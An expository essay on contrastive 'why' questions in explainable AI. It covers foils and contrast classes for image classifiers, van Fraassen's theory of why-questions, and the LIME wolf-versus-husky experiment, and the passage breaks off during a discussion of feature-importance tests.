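# Contrastive "why" questions about machine-learning outputs

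## What the question "why this label?" leaves open

A contrastive "why" question asks why one thing is the case rather than another. In machine learning, it usually concerns the output of a trained program, such as the label on a photograph or the decision on a loan. Someone who asks why an image classifier labelled a photo "crow" may want to know why it did not choose "magpie", why it did not choose "aeroplane", or why it labelled yesterday's photo "raven" instead. All three questions can be worded the same way, but an answer to one may be useless for the others.

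Philosophers have written about such questions since about 1980. These questions matter for explainable AI, which develops methods for explaining what AI systems do, because people will question these systems in the same shortened form they use with each other. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) surveyed more than 250 publications from the social sciences and philosophy on how people explain things. His first finding was that people ask why one event happened instead of another, even when they mention only the event that happened. He complained that most work in explainable AI at the time relied on researchers' own intuitions about what a good explanation is.

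### From pixels to a label

An image classifier takes in a photograph as a grid of numbers. Each pixel has three, for the strength of red, green and blue, usually from 0 to 255, so a photo 224 pixels square comes to 150,528 numbers. A neural network passes these through many layers of arithmetic, using weights adjusted during training on a large set of photos with known labels. It then produces one raw score, called a logit, for every label on a fixed list. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) gives 1,000 labels for the most widely used version of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photos.

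Logits can be negative and have no natural unit. To turn them into probabilities, the program applies the softmax function, which raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, then divides each result by the sum of them all. A toy classifier with three labels might produce logits of 5 for "crow", 3 for "magpie" and 0 for "aeroplane". Softmax turns these into roughly 88 per cent for "crow", 12 per cent for "magpie" and under 1 per cent for "aeroplane", and the classifier outputs "crow" because it has the highest probability.

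These probabilities are already comparisons between the labels. If the magpie logit fell from 3 to 0 and nothing else changed, the probability of "crow" would rise to about 99 per cent, although the crow logit would still be 5. So the answer to "why is the probability of 'crow' so high?" may be mainly that the magpie logit is low.

None of these numbers shows which parts of the photo mattered. To find out, researchers compute an attribution, which divides an output score among the parts of the input. They often display it as a heatmap the same shape as the photo, with the brightest colours on the parts that count most. The division is exact for a very simple model whose score is a sum of a few features, each multiplied by a weight. Each feature's share is then its weight times its value. A deep network's score is not a sum of this kind, so attribution methods have to approximate it with one.

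The saliency map, which dates from 2013, is among the simplest of these methods. Mucsányi and colleagues explain it with a single pixel in a photo of a cat. Suppose that raising the pixel's red value from 232 to 233, with everything else unchanged, lowers the cat score from 96.5 to 96.4 per cent. The change in the score divided by the change in the pixel approximates a derivative, and the size of that derivative sets the pixel's brightness on the map. This measures how sensitive the score is to the pixel, which is not quite the same as how much the pixel contributes to the score. Testing the pixels one at a time would take one run of the network per pixel, plus one for the unaltered photo, but calculus gives all the derivatives from one forward pass and one backward pass through the network. The maps tend to be noisy, and the basic version doesn't show whether brightening a pixel raises or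 lowers the score.

A saliency map is always computed for one label, in practice nearly always the one the classifier gave. A map of the crow logit marks the pixels to which that logit is sensitive, and it doesn't use the magpie logit. The method still makes a comparison, between the photo and a copy with one pixel changed very slightly. The textbook calls the question behind this comparison "oddly artificial", and probably few people outside a laboratory would ask it. It also describes a cruder test, which covers a patch of the cat photo with grey and measures how the score changes. Filling the patch with a piece of a dog photo instead changes the question, because the test then measures which parts of the photo count towards "cat" rather than "dog".

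### The missing alternative

*Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018) illustrates the difficulty with a program that correctly labels a picture of a crow. If someone asks why it chose that label, a good attribution would highlight the beak, feathers, wings, feet and colour. Someone who asks why the program chose "crow" instead of "magpie" already knows that the picture shows a bird. Magpies also have beaks, feathers, wings and feet, so the useful answer is that a magpie has white plumage and this bird has none. If the question is why the program chose "crow" instead of "aeroplane", the beak, feathers and feet are a good answer. The wings don't help because aeroplanes have them too, and the absence of white is irrelevant.

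Miller's invented case shows which answer would be good if the program told birds apart roughly as a birdwatcher does. A real network may have learned to do it differently. Mucsányi and colleagues mention a classifier that could recognise cars by the highway in the background, because the two often appear together in the training photos. A crow classifier might similarly depend on bare branches. Naming the magpie makes clear which question is being asked, but somebody still has to test whether an answer is true of the network.

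When there are few enough features, one can read the answers directly from them. In his survey, Miller imagines a classifier for arthropods (the group that includes insects and spiders) and gives a simple lay scheme of five features: number of legs, number of eyes, number of wings, whether the animal has a stinger, and whether its eyes are compound. If the label is "beetle", comparing the rows of his scheme gives a different answer for each alternative.

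| Why "beetle" rather than … | Features that differ |
|---|---|
| "spider"? | six legs, where a spider has eight; two eyes, where a spider has eight; compound eyes; two wings, where a spider has none |
| "bee"? | no stinger; two eyes, where a bee has five; two wings, where a bee has four |
| "fly"? | two eyes, where a fly has five |

Having six legs is a good reason for the label "beetle" rather than "spider", but not rather than "fly". The number of eyes is the only feature that separates the beetle from all the others, so it is the best short answer for someone with no particular alternative in mind.

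The standard illustration in philosophy is a story about Willie Sutton (1901–80), an American bank robber who claimed to have stolen some $2 million in more than 20 robberies, according to The Columbia Electronic Encyclopedia's *Sutton, Willie*. When someone asked him why he robbed banks, he supposedly replied, "Because that's where the money is." The fact-checking site Snopes reports that Sutton denied ever saying this, although the title of one of his memoirs, *Where the Money Was*, plays on the line.

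The philosopher Alan Garfinkel used the anecdote in 1981, and the example works whether or not the exchange took place. *50 words for snow 7* (2017), a post on the philosopher's blog Evolving Thoughts, fills in the two sets of alternatives. The questioner wanted to know why Sutton robbed banks instead of making an honest living, while Sutton explained why he robbed banks and not, say, corner shops. His answer is true but doesn't explain why he became a robber. Garfinkel concluded, in a phrase that Miller quotes, that we explain a "state of affairs together with a definite space of alternatives to it". Similarly, a heatmap of the crow logit, given to someone who expected a magpie, can be accurate about the network and still miss what the person wanted to know.

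In a contrastive "why" question, the *fact* is the output that needs explaining, here the label "crow". A *foil* is an alternative that did not occur, such as the label "magpie". The *contrast class* consists of the fact and the foils that the question considers; the philosopher Bas van Fraassen made it central to his theory of why-questions in 1980. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) points out that this set often depends on context, including the asker's interests. For a classifier with 1,000 labels, the contrast class might hold all 1,000 or only two. A birdwatcher who asks "why a crow?" probably has a handful of similar birds in mind. An engineer who pointed the camera at a runway to count aircraft has "aeroplane" in mind, and may not care which bird it was.

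A foil can even lie outside the list of labels. In a dialogue Miller wrote for his imaginary arthropod classifier, the program labels a picture "spider" because of the eight legs. The user objects that an octopus can have eight legs too, and asks why the label was not "octopus". The reply is that the program only classifies arthropods. Such a program has no logit for "octopus", so nothing in the picture could explain why it did not choose that label.

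People leave the foil unsaid because it is usually clear from the situation. Miller reports from the social sciences that people ask contrastive questions when something surprises them. The foil is then what they had expected. It is usually similar to the fact, so "why crow rather than magpie?" is a more likely question than "why crow rather than emu?". A human listener can often guess the foil from the speaker's tone or from what the speaker knows about birds. A program that receives only the photo has no such clues, so the user needs to state the foil. MYCIN, a medical expert system from the 1970s, let users do this by asking "Why didn't you do X?".

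### Another label, another image, another time

The contrast in a "why" question can fall on any part of the sentence. Mucsányi and colleagues find three foils in the question "Why did Elizabeth open the door?": she might have left the door closed, she might have opened the window, or Michael might have opened the door. Questions about a classifier are ambiguous in the same way, and a scheme by the philosophers Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber, which Miller adopts, resolves most of the ambiguity. They start from a plain-fact question, "Why does object *a* have property P?", and distinguish three ways of adding a contrast.

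| Type | General form | Example for a classifier |
|---|---|---|
| P-contrast (between properties) | Why does *a* have property P rather than property Q? | Why did this photo get the label "crow" rather than "magpie"? |
| O-contrast (between objects) | Why does *a* have property P while *b* has property Q? | Why did this photo get "crow" when the next one got "raven"? |
| T-contrast (between times) | Why does *a* have property P at one time but property Q at another? | Why does this photo get "crow" now, when it got "raven" before the retraining? |

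In a P-contrast, the photo and the network stay fixed. "Magpie" is a foil in the full sense because the photo did not get that label and could not have got it together with "crow", since the classifier outputs only one label. The answer has to come from how the photo's features affect the logits for "crow" and "magpie".

An O-contrast compares two things that both happened. For example, a classifier labelled one photo "crow" and another "raven", though it could have labelled both "crow" without contradiction. The philosopher Petri Ylikoski calls the second event a *surrogate* because it stands in for a claim about the first. The raven photo is a convenient model of what the crow photo would have had to look like to get the label "raven". But the two photos also differ in light, background, pose and much else, and most of those differences may have had no effect on the label.

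*Causation, Unification, and the Adequacy of Explanations of Facts* (Weber and Van Bouwel 2009) illustrates the same problem with two invented cities, Koch City and Miasma City, which have always had cholera epidemics at the same time, after heavy rain. One wet summer only Miasma City has an epidemic, and the explanation is that Koch City has by then finished a sewage system. Weber and Van Bouwel insist that the observed difference between the cities is not enough to establish this explanation, which also needs separate evidence that sewage systems prevent cholera. Someone who notices that the crow photo has a grey sky and the raven photo a blue one needs separate evidence too. The sky explains the labels only if changing it, while leaving the bird alone, would change the network's output, which is easy to test, at least for a classifier.

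In a T-contrast, the photo is identical in both runs, so no feature of the photo can account for the change in label by itself. The explanation must include a change to the program between the two runs, such as new training photos, different weights or a revised list of labels. A heatmap from the current network, however good, cannot show what changed because it contains no information about the earlier version, so one would need to run both versions.

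Miller groups the O- and T-contrasts as "congruent" questions, with the form "why P but Q?", and keeps "why P rather than Q?" for the P-contrast. The grouping helps anyone building an explanation tool, because a congruent question requires a second input or a second version of the network, while a P-contrast requires only a second label.

Some questions fall outside all three types. Weber and Van Bouwel imagine that John has stolen a bike and Peter a CD player. One can ask why John stole a bike rather than something else, or why he stole something rather than nothing, which is the same ambiguity as Sutton's. But one can also ask simply why John stole a bike, or why both men stole something, and Weber and Van Bouwel treat these as proper questions in their own right. For a classifier, the last question would be why two very different photos both got the label "crow", and the answer would cite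 what the photos share. Their position is hard to reconcile with Miller's stronger claim that people do not ask why an event happened, only why it happened instead of another. The weaker claim, that a bare question often has an unstated foil, is enough to make "why this label?" risky to answer without checking what the person meant.

Mucsányi and colleagues criticise researchers in their own field, explainable AI, for often asking why an image was categorised as A with no foil in mind. They suggest that asking why the image was categorised as A, not B, would perhaps be less ambiguous because it makes the foil clear. Someone who wants a comparison with a different photo, or with last month's version of the network, would have to name that as well.

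## The three parts of a why-question

Two people can both ask "why crow rather than magpie?" and want different answers. One may want to know what in the photo made the difference, and the other what in the training did. Van Fraassen's 1980 theory therefore treats the kind of reason wanted as a separate part of the question, alongside the fact and its alternatives. The theory also covers what counts as an answer, when to correct a question instead of answering it, and what makes one answer better than another.

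### From deductions to questions

For decades, philosophers of science mostly discussed explanation without mentioning the person who asks for it. Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo (2024), in *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens*, treat 1948 as the turning point in the subject, when Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws and the conditions at the time. For example, the laws of refraction and the fact that a straight oar is partly under water together imply that the oar will look bent, and this deduction is the same no matter who asks.

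Sylvain Bromberger started from the question instead. According to van Fraassen's *Empiricism and Scientific Methodology* (1980), Bromberger gave every why-question the form "Why (is it the case that) P?" and called the statement P the question's presupposition. "Why did the conductor become warped during the short circuit?" is an appropriate question only if the conductor did warp then. If it had warped much earlier, the right response would be to point out the mistake.

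Bengt Hansson found a gap in this scheme, which is that Bromberger's form is the same whichever foil the question has in mind. Hansson circulated this work in 1974 but did not publish it. Garfinkel and Jon Dorling also made the point, but van Fraassen thought Hansson had been first. Van Fraassen's example is "Why did Adam eat the apple?", which, like the question about Elizabeth and the door, has three possible foils. Someone else might have eaten the apple, Adam might have eaten some other fruit in the garden, or he might have handed the apple back to Eve untouched. "Because he was hungry" is a good answer if the foil is handing it back, but it doesn't explain the choice of fruit, since a pear would have fed him too.

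The choice of alternatives can even determine whether a why-question has an answer. In van Fraassen's example, a mother asks why her eldest son has paresis, a paralysis that can follow untreated syphilis. If she is comparing him with her other sons, "because he had untreated syphilis" is a good answer. But if someone asks after hearing that everyone in his country club has a history of untreated syphilis, the comparison is with the other members, and the same answer doesn't explain why he in particular has paresis.

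### Fact, contrast class and relevance relation

In *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation* (Van Fraassen 1980), a why-question is a set of three things, or in symbols:

Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩

P is the fact, which van Fraassen calls the topic. X is the contrast class, which he treats as a set of propositions. R is the relevance relation, which determines what sort of thing can count as a reason.

His main example is "Why is this conductor warped?" The fact to be explained is that the conductor is warped. The contrast class might include another conductor warping instead, or this one keeping its shape. Even once the contrast class is settled, people might want different kinds of reason. Someone might want the events that led to the warping, such as a human error or moisture condensing in a switch. Someone who knows those events might want the standing conditions that allowed them to have this effect,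 such as a magnetic field of a certain strength. A third person might ask, perhaps mistakenly, what purpose the warping serves in the power station.

Applied to a photo, the parts look like this:

| Part of the question | Warped conductor | Label on a photo |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | This conductor warped | This photo got the label "crow" |
| Contrast class | It warped; it kept its shape | It got "crow"; it got "magpie" |
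| Relevance relation | Events that led up to the warping | Visible features of the photo that affected the label |
| A possible reason | Moisture condensed in a switch | The bird has no white plumage |

R links a possible reason to the fact and the contrast class taken together because, according to van Fraassen, one person in one conversation may want different kinds of reason for different contrasts. Someone might ask for the circumstances that led Adam to eat the apple rather than the pear (Eve offered him an apple), and for his motives in eating it rather than refusing it. Similarly, a birdwatcher might want a feature of the photo to explain "crow rather than magpie". Crows and ravens look much alike, so for "crow rather than raven" she might want to know whether the training photos included many more crows than ravens.

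Shaheen (2010), in *Relevance-Based Partition Semantics for Why-Questions*, suggests finding the contrast class by looking for an earlier question that the fact answers. If "The shadow is 10 feet long" answers "How long is the shadow?", the alternatives are other lengths. If it answers "What is 10 feet long?", the alternatives are other objects, such as a tape measure. Similarly, "This photo got 'crow'" could answer "Which label did this photo get?", which gives a P-contrast, or "Which of these photos got 'crow'?", which gives an O-contrast.

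### Direct answers

Van Fraassen follows the logician Nuel Belnap in starting from the *direct answer*, which gives just enough information to answer the question completely. If the question is whether you can get to Victoria both by ferry and by plane, "You can get to Victoria both by ferry and by plane" is a direct answer. "You can get there by ferry" is only a partial answer. Adding that the ferry ride is not to be missed gives more information than a direct answer needs.

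For a why-question, a direct answer has the form "P in contrast to the rest of X because A". The proposition A is the core of the answer, and people usually shorten the whole thing to "because A". The exact definition is that B is a direct answer to ⟨P, X, R⟩ if there is some proposition A such that:

- A bears the relation R to P and X; and
- B is true exactly when P is true, every other member of X is false, and A is true.

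With the contrast class in the table, one direct answer is "This photo got 'crow', it did not get 'magpie', and the bird has no white plumage." The definition doesn't require the plumage to have produced the label, which may seem odd. Van Fraassen holds that "because" only signals that A is a reason of the sort requested. If someone asks him why he got up at seven and wants to know what events led up to it, he can reply, "Because the milkman's clatter woke me." If the person wants a motive, he'd say that he had no real reason, and that the milkman woke him and he got up from habit. Both replies mention that the milkman woke him, but only the first introduces this with "because".

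Any causal requirement therefore has to be part of R. In the table, R admits only features that affected the label, so a feature that the network ignored cannot be the core of an answer, although it could be under a looser R. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon later criticised van Fraassen for setting no general limits on R.

### Presuppositions and corrections

In Belnap's logic, a question presupposes whatever all of its direct answers imply. "Did you wear the black hat yesterday or the white one?" presupposes that you wore one of them. If you wore neither, you would say so, and this reply is a *corrective answer*, meaning one that denies a presupposition. Applied to the definition above, Belnap's rule gives a why-question three presuppositions:

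1. The fact is true.
2. Every other member of the contrast class is false.
3. At least one proposition that bears the relevance relation to the fact and the contrast class is true.

A why-question fails most simply when the asker is wrong about the fact. If the classifier chose "raven", the reply to "why crow?" is that it didn't choose "crow".

The presupposition that the foils are false can fail for a multi-label classifier. Such a classifier decides yes or no for each label separately, so a photo of two birds can get both "crow" and "magpie". Asking why this photo got "crow" rather than "magpie" is then like asking why Peter rather than Paul has paresis when both have it. The program should reply that it gave both labels.

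Some philosophers have wanted to relax this presupposition. Shaheen reports that Charles Cross proposed in 1991 to allow contrast classes whose members are all true, because people do ask why someone drinks too much even when everyone around him does too. Shaheen answers that a good reason has to favour the fact over its alternatives, and that the right alternatives depend on the situation. If little is known about the drinker, the alternative may be that he doesn't drink too much. By the same reasoning, when every photo in a folder is labelled "crow", someone who asks "why did this one get 'crow'?" is probably asking why it didn't get a different label, since the other photos all got the same one.

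Shaheen also goes further than van Fraassen, requiring that no two members of a contrast class can both be true. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton argues that "why P rather than Q?" doesn't presuppose this. If he asks why Jane rather than Frank won the Philosophy Prize, he won't withdraw the question on learning that the committee sometimes awards two prizes. He presupposes only that Frank didn't win.

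The disagreement makes no difference for a classifier that outputs one label. For a multi-label classifier, Lipton's version is closer to how people talk. If the classifier outputs only "crow", it makes sense to ask why it didn't output "magpie", although it could have output both. But Shaheen's requirement reveals an ambiguity in that question. It would make the alternatives whole outputs ("crow" alone, "magpie" alone, both or neither), so the user would have to choose between "why not 'magpie' instead?" and "why not 'magpie' as well?" The second question is only about what kept the magpie score low.

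A foil can also be missing from the program's list of labels, as in Miller's dialogue about the arthropod classifier and the octopus. The program labeled the picture "spider" and not "octopus", so the presuppositions about the fact and the foil both hold. Whether the remaining presupposition holds depends on R. If R admits only features of the picture that decided between the two labels, the presupposition fails because there are none, and the program should correct the question by explaining that it has no "octopus" label. If R also admits facts about the program's design, "'octopus' is not on the list" is a direct answer. The reply could be worded the same way in both cases.

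### When a question arises

People often ask why-questions without knowing whether an answer exists. Van Fraassen therefore distinguishes a question whose presuppositions are all true from one that *arises* in a context. Let K be everything that the people in the conversation accept, including background theory and particular facts. A question arises if K implies that the fact is true and the foils are false, and K does not imply that any presupposition is false.

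Suppose the man with the octopus question has never seen the program's list of labels and wants an answer that names a feature of the picture. What he accepts is compatible with some feature having ruled out "octopus", so the question arises for him. It has no true answer, because "octopus" is not on the list, and it does not arise for the programmer, who knows this.

The reverse can happen too. A visitor sees "crow" on a screen and doesn't know whether the classifier can give several labels. Even if the photo got no other label, "why 'crow' rather than 'magpie'?" does not yet arise for her, because it might have got "magpie" too, as far as she knows. She first needs to find out which labels the photo got. An explanation tool has the output and the list of labels, so it can check both things before it computes anything and return a correction if one is needed.

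### How an answer favours the fact

A direct answer can be true and still be poor. Van Fraassen proposed judging an answer by how probable the reason A is given K, how strongly A favours the fact over the foils, and how the answer compares with other possible answers. He had "rather less confidence" in this part of his theory than in the rest.

Favouring depends on probabilities, but someone who asks why the photo got "crow" already knows that it did. For them the probability of "crow" is 1, and no reason could raise it. Van Fraassen therefore uses only a part of K, which he calls K(Q). It contains general theory and some other known facts, but nothing that implies the fact to be explained. For a classifier, K(Q) might include how the program usually labels photos of black birds, but not how it labelled this one.

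The figures below are invented. They show how likely someone with that general knowledge would consider each label, before and after learning the reason "the bird has no white plumage". They are not softmax outputs, which already depend on the whole photo.

| Label | Probability before | Probability after | Odds of "crow" against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crow | 0.30 | 0.48 | – |
| Magpie | 0.30 | 0.02 | from 1:1 to 24:1 |
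| Raven | 0.30 | 0.48 | from 1:1 to 1:1 |
| All other labels together | 0.10 | 0.02 | from 3:1 to 24:1 |

If the contrast class is "crow" and "magpie", the answer is very good, because the odds of "crow" against "magpie" go from even to 24 to 1 (0.48 / 0.02). If the contrast class is "crow" and "raven", the answer is useless, because the probability of "raven" rises as much as the probability of "crow" and the odds stay even.

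With all three birds in the contrast class, the result is in between. Van Fraassen gives no formula for favouring, but he says an answer should raise the lowest odds of the fact against any foil and reduce the number of foils at those lowest odds. Here the lowest odds stay at 1:1 because of the raven, but the number of foils at those odds falls from two to one, so the answer helps somewhat.

An answer can favour the fact even while making it less probable. In van Fraassen's example, the fact and its nine rivals each start with a probability of 0.099. After the answer, the fact's probability falls to 0.090 but is well above that of every rival. By contrast, the answer in Nancy Cartwright's example makes the fact less probable without favouring it. The question is "Why is this plant alive?" and the answer is "It was sprayed with defoliant".

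Hansson had proposed a simpler test that uses only the probabilities after the answer. A good answer makes the fact more probable than the average member of the contrast class. The test correctly accepts "no white plumage" as an answer to "why crow rather than magpie?", since crow's 0.48 is above the average of 0.48 and 0.02. It also correctly rejects that answer to "why crow rather than raven?", since 0.48 only equals the average for those two labels. But the test can accept irrelevant reasons. Suppose "aeroplane" has 0.05 of the 0.10 that belongs to the other labels, and the answer to "why crow rather than aeroplane?" is that someone took the photo on a Tuesday. This changes no probabilities, but the answer passes because "crow" is still at 0.30, above the average of 0.175. Van Fraassen made a similar objection: almost everyone who takes vitamin C for a cold recovers, so Hansson's test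 would accept the vitamin as the reason even if it has no effect. Comparing the odds before and after the answer solves this problem, because learning that the photo was taken on a Tuesday leaves them at 6 to 1.

The comparison with other answers includes checking for what philosophers call *screening off*. One reason screens off another if, once the first is known, the second makes no further difference to the probability of the fact. Van Fraassen describes a university that admitted women at a lower rate than men, although each department admitted both at about the same rate. Women tended to apply to departments that admitted fewer people. If Janet applied in history and was turned down, "she applied in history" is a better answer than "she is a woman", because her sex makes no further difference once the department is known. Similarly, if a crow classifier depends on bare branches, "someone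 took the photo in winter" may favour "crow", but it is screened off once the answer mentions the branches, provided winter affects the label in no other way.

These tests work less well for a neural network than for a university. Suppose the answer lists every pixel value in the photo, and the accepted background includes the network's weights. Together they imply the label "crow" and rule out every other label, so the answer favours "crow" as strongly as van Fraassen's test allows, whatever the contrast class. The list also screens off every answer about plumage or branches, but it wouldn't help anyone with a question about the bird.

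Van Fraassen's defence has to come from the relevance relation. Someone who wants a feature they can see in the photo has not asked for a table of numbers, and he warns that screening off matters only when the proposition that screens off the others is itself an answer to the question. He likewise holds that an omniscient being with no particular interests would have no explanations in the ordinary sense, because no why-question would ever arise for it.

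Van Fraassen admits that he can say little about how to choose K(Q), which is a more serious gap. People mostly agree on the background theory in a mature science, but the "theory" of a network may be only a guess that it classifies birds by plumage. If the guess is wrong, the figures in the table are wrong too, and "no white plumage" only seems to favour "crow" over "magpie".

### Worrall's objection

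John Worrall criticized this account in *An Unreal Image* (1984), his review of van Fraassen's book. According to Naik and Turán's *Explanation from Specification* (2020), he argued that contrastive questions do not apply to scientific explanation, and that contexts and relevance relations add needless complexity by going beyond classical logic. Lipton has answered the first objection, but the second has more merit.

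In the simplest formal models of language, two propositions that are true in exactly the same circumstances count as one proposition. Van Fraassen saw that relevance poses a problem for this rule. Given modern physics, a sample has the atomic structure of sodium exactly when it has sodium's characteristic spectrum, since no other material has that spectrum. But citing the structure answers some questions about the sample that citing the spectrum does not. Similarly, leaving ties aside, the classifier labels a photo "crow" exactly when the crow logit is the highest, yet the high logit explains the label and not vice versa. To distinguish such propositions, van Fraassen turned to more elaborate logics. The computer scientists Naik and Turán agree with Worrall that nonclassical logics can require too much computation, and they leave open whether the move is necessary.

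Simpler versions lose distinctions that people need. Without the contrast class, Adam's three questions become one. (Dennis Temple later reduced the question to "why P and not Q?", but even that version keeps the foil.) Without the relevance relation, van Fraassen argues, "because the barometer fell" would be a good answer to "why is there a storm?", since a falling barometer makes a storm more likely than calm weather. Similarly, if a photographer named a photo's file "crow_17", the name makes the label "crow" much more likely, but it didn't affect the network's output, because the network receives only the pixels. Only a relevance relation that limits answers to features of the photo rules out the file name as an answer.

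Other early readers were more sympathetic than Worrall. A. J. Ayer, reviewing *The Scientific Image* in the *London Review of Books*, thought van Fraassen was right to insist on both the contrast class and the relevance relation. He also thought it a great merit that the account does without counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if things had been different. In that respect the theory is simpler than many of its rivals.

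Most of the complexity that worried Worrall belongs to the general theory of propositions, and an explanation tool doesn't need it. The tool needs to record a label, one or more foils and a choice from a short list of kinds of reason. Naik and Turán propose that the user specify the type of explanation and a designer build a program to produce it. For example, a chemist might ask which part of a molecule led a network to classify it as it did. Naik and Turán keep the relevance relation but simplify further by reducing the contrast to "why this output and not something else?", though they note that a designer could restore the full version. The drawback is that, with the figures above for a photo of a crow, a user who had the raven in mind could get "no white plumage" as the answer.

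## What kind of reason is being asked for

Even when the fact and the foil are settled, a question such as "why did this photo get 'wolf' rather than 'husky'?" can have several good answers. The person asking may want a feature of the photo, an event in the classifier's history, a purpose or a justification. All four can be worked out for a classifier that researchers deliberately trained badly in 2016.

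### One husky, four answers

*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced LIME, or "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", a method for explaining a single output of any classifier. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, runs the classifier on each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. For a photo, it hides different patches and then highlights those with the largest weights.

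The researchers wanted to know whether such explanations help people notice a bad classifier, so they made one. They chose 20 training photos by hand so that every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. They fed the output of an early layer of Inception, an image network Google had already trained, into a logistic regression, which is a weighted sum with a cut-off between two labels. On 60 further photos, the classifier chose "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise. The animal's colour, position and pose made no difference, so a husky photographed on snow was labelled "wolf".

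This classifier has two labels and a single score, so anything that counts towards "wolf" counts equally against "husky". Naming the foil therefore adds nothing to the question. Any remaining ambiguity comes from the relevance relation, the part of the question that determines what kind of reason counts as an answer.

| Kind of reason | Answer | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Feature of the photo | There is snow in the background | Replacing the snow with grass, and leaving the dog alone, changes the label to "husky" |
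| History of the classifier | In the training photos, all the wolves had snow behind them and no husky did | After retraining on photos with snow behind both animals, the same photo gets "husky" |
| Purpose | The researchers wanted a classifier that makes this mistake | Their own statement, or a record of how they picked the photos |
| Justification | Nothing justifies the label | The animal is a husky, and snow is a poor guide to which animal is in a photo |

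The pattern in the 60 photos already supports the first answer, but an edited copy of the husky photo would be stronger evidence.

The second answer needs a different experiment. The researchers skewed the training photos, but the skew explains the label only if other photos would have led to a different label. The early layer of Inception may also have contributed. Such layers respond mainly to edges, colours and simple textures, so a classifier built on one might rely on the background even if it were trained on less skewed photos. Keeping the 20 photos and switching to a later layer would test whether the choice of layer matters.

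We know the classifier's purpose because the researchers stated it; no experiment on the classifier could establish it. The purpose explains the mistake only because the researchers wanted the mistake. If a wildlife service had built the same program to count wolves, that purpose might explain why the program has only two labels, but not why it gave a husky the wrong one.

"Nothing justifies it" is a corrective answer in van Fraassen's sense, because it denies that there is any true reason of the kind requested. But snow could be weak evidence for "wolf" in a region where people photograph wolves mostly in winter and huskies all year round. We can't learn from the 20 training photos whether such a region exists, because the researchers chose them to create the pattern. A label can also be correct without being justified. This classifier labeled wolves on snow correctly, but for the same bad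 reason.

The researchers showed ten of the classifier's outputs, eight of them correct, to 27 graduate students who had taken a graduate machine-learning course. They asked the students whether they trusted the algorithm to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they showed the same photos with LIME's explanations and asked again. The number of students who mentioned snow or the background rose from 12 to 25, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3.

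To explain how the algorithm tells the animals apart, one must identify the features it uses, while explaining whether to trust it requires something closer to a justification. LIME's highlighted patches show only the features. The students had to know already that snow is not part of a wolf and that classifiers pick up accidental patterns, and the researchers had recruited people with that background. The sample was small, as the researchers acknowledge, and some of the change may have come from looking at the photos a second time.

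### Asking the user to choose

Naik and Turán treat the relevance relation as the user's specification for the explainer program that the designer builds. If no explainer can meet the specification, because there is too little information or the computation would take too long, the designer should show why. To make the choice of relation easier, they suggest that designers work out a menu of possible types for each field. They start from a list in the philosophical literature of what a person who asks why may want: causal factors, a justification, a purpose, a motive or a function.

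Naik and Turán give the example of Bayesian networks, which represent how probabilities depend on one another. The diagram of such a network is fairly easy to read, but the calculations that lead from evidence to a conclusion are not. In their 2017 forensic work, Timmer and colleagues treat a why-question about the conclusion as a request for arguments, so their system replaces the calculation with arguments built from the evidence. Naik and Turán add that the system's rules for deciding which arguments prevail don't match how people judge arguments particularly well. A designer can therefore satisfy a specification that is not quite what users had in mind.

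In the husky example, the basic version of the scheme gives the explainer only the network and the photo. These are enough to find out that the snow mattered, but they don't include the 20 training photos or a record of what the researchers intended. For an answer about history, the designer would have to supply the training set and allow for retraining. Naik and Turán do leave room for explainers involved in training. Unless someone supplies documents that record the researchers' intentions, the program can't answer a user who picks "purpose" from the menu.

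Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, proposes four types of explanation, which differ in whether they concern the model's workings or its social setting and in whether they concern a particular case or a general pattern.

| | Particular case | General pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Workings of the model | *Diagnostic*: what in the model contributed to this output | *Expectation*: what outputs the model tends to give |
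| Social setting | *Explication*: what makes the output understandable to a person | *Role*: whether the model suits the job people have given it |

Yao separates the types by what each helps someone change. A Diagnostic explanation helps someone change the output of a particular trained model, and an Expectation explanation helps them choose a design that gives broad guarantees. Explication leads to changes in how a system presents its results, and Role explanations lead to changes in human oversight or regulation. None can replace the others. For example, if a patient gets the wrong prescription, learning that a qualified doctor wrote it settles whether that person was allowed to prescribe, but not whether the doctor misjudged the case or used a faulty instrument.

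LIME counts as Diagnostic in this scheme, and Yao would rather call such tools "AI Model Diagnostics" than explanations. Yao compares them to a plane's flight recorder. Crash investigators begin with the recorder, but the causes may lie with the pilots, the maintenance crew or the operating procedures, which they cannot examine through the recorder alone.

For the husky, the snow in the photo would be a Diagnostic explanation, and the pattern across the 60 photos would be an Expectation explanation. Whether anyone should use the classifier is a question about its role. The skewed training photos don't clearly fit any of Yao's four types, and Explication is not really a kind of reason, since a clear explanation and a muddled one can both cite the snow. So I would treat the types as a list of what people want explanations to do rather than a list of relevance relations. Yao says that the scheme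 is neither complete nor the only one possible.

### The model or the world

Deciding that a "why" question asks for causes still leaves open what they are causes of. Watson (2022), in *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*, complains that everyone wants explanations to be faithful, but few people say what they should be faithful to. He states the field's central question in contrastive form, asking why the model predicted this outcome rather than some alternative for this input.

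In his example, a model diagnoses a man called Jack with a rare disease. Jack has no symptoms and the treatment is potentially dangerous, so he wants to know why. Suppose the model withdraws the diagnosis when given a copy of Jack's record with a lower heart rate and everything else unchanged. Then his heart rate was responsible for the model's output, but it may have nothing to do with causing the disease. It could stand in for some process that nobody measured, and a body with that lower heart rate and all of Jack's other readings might be biologically impossible.

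Explaining the model is usually much easier than explaining Jack's body. If the model has stopped learning, involves no randomness and takes little compute to run, researchers can change any input and see how the output changes, which they can't do with Jack.

Watson thinks that this confusion lies behind a long dispute over how to measure the importance of a feature. Write X<sub>j</sub> for the feature, X<sub>−j</sub> for all the other features, Y for the outcome, and ⊥ for "is statistically independent of". The two sides test different hypotheses of no importance:

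- marginal: X<sub>j</sub> ⊥ {Y, X<sub>−j</sub>}, so the feature is unrelated to the outcome and to the other features;
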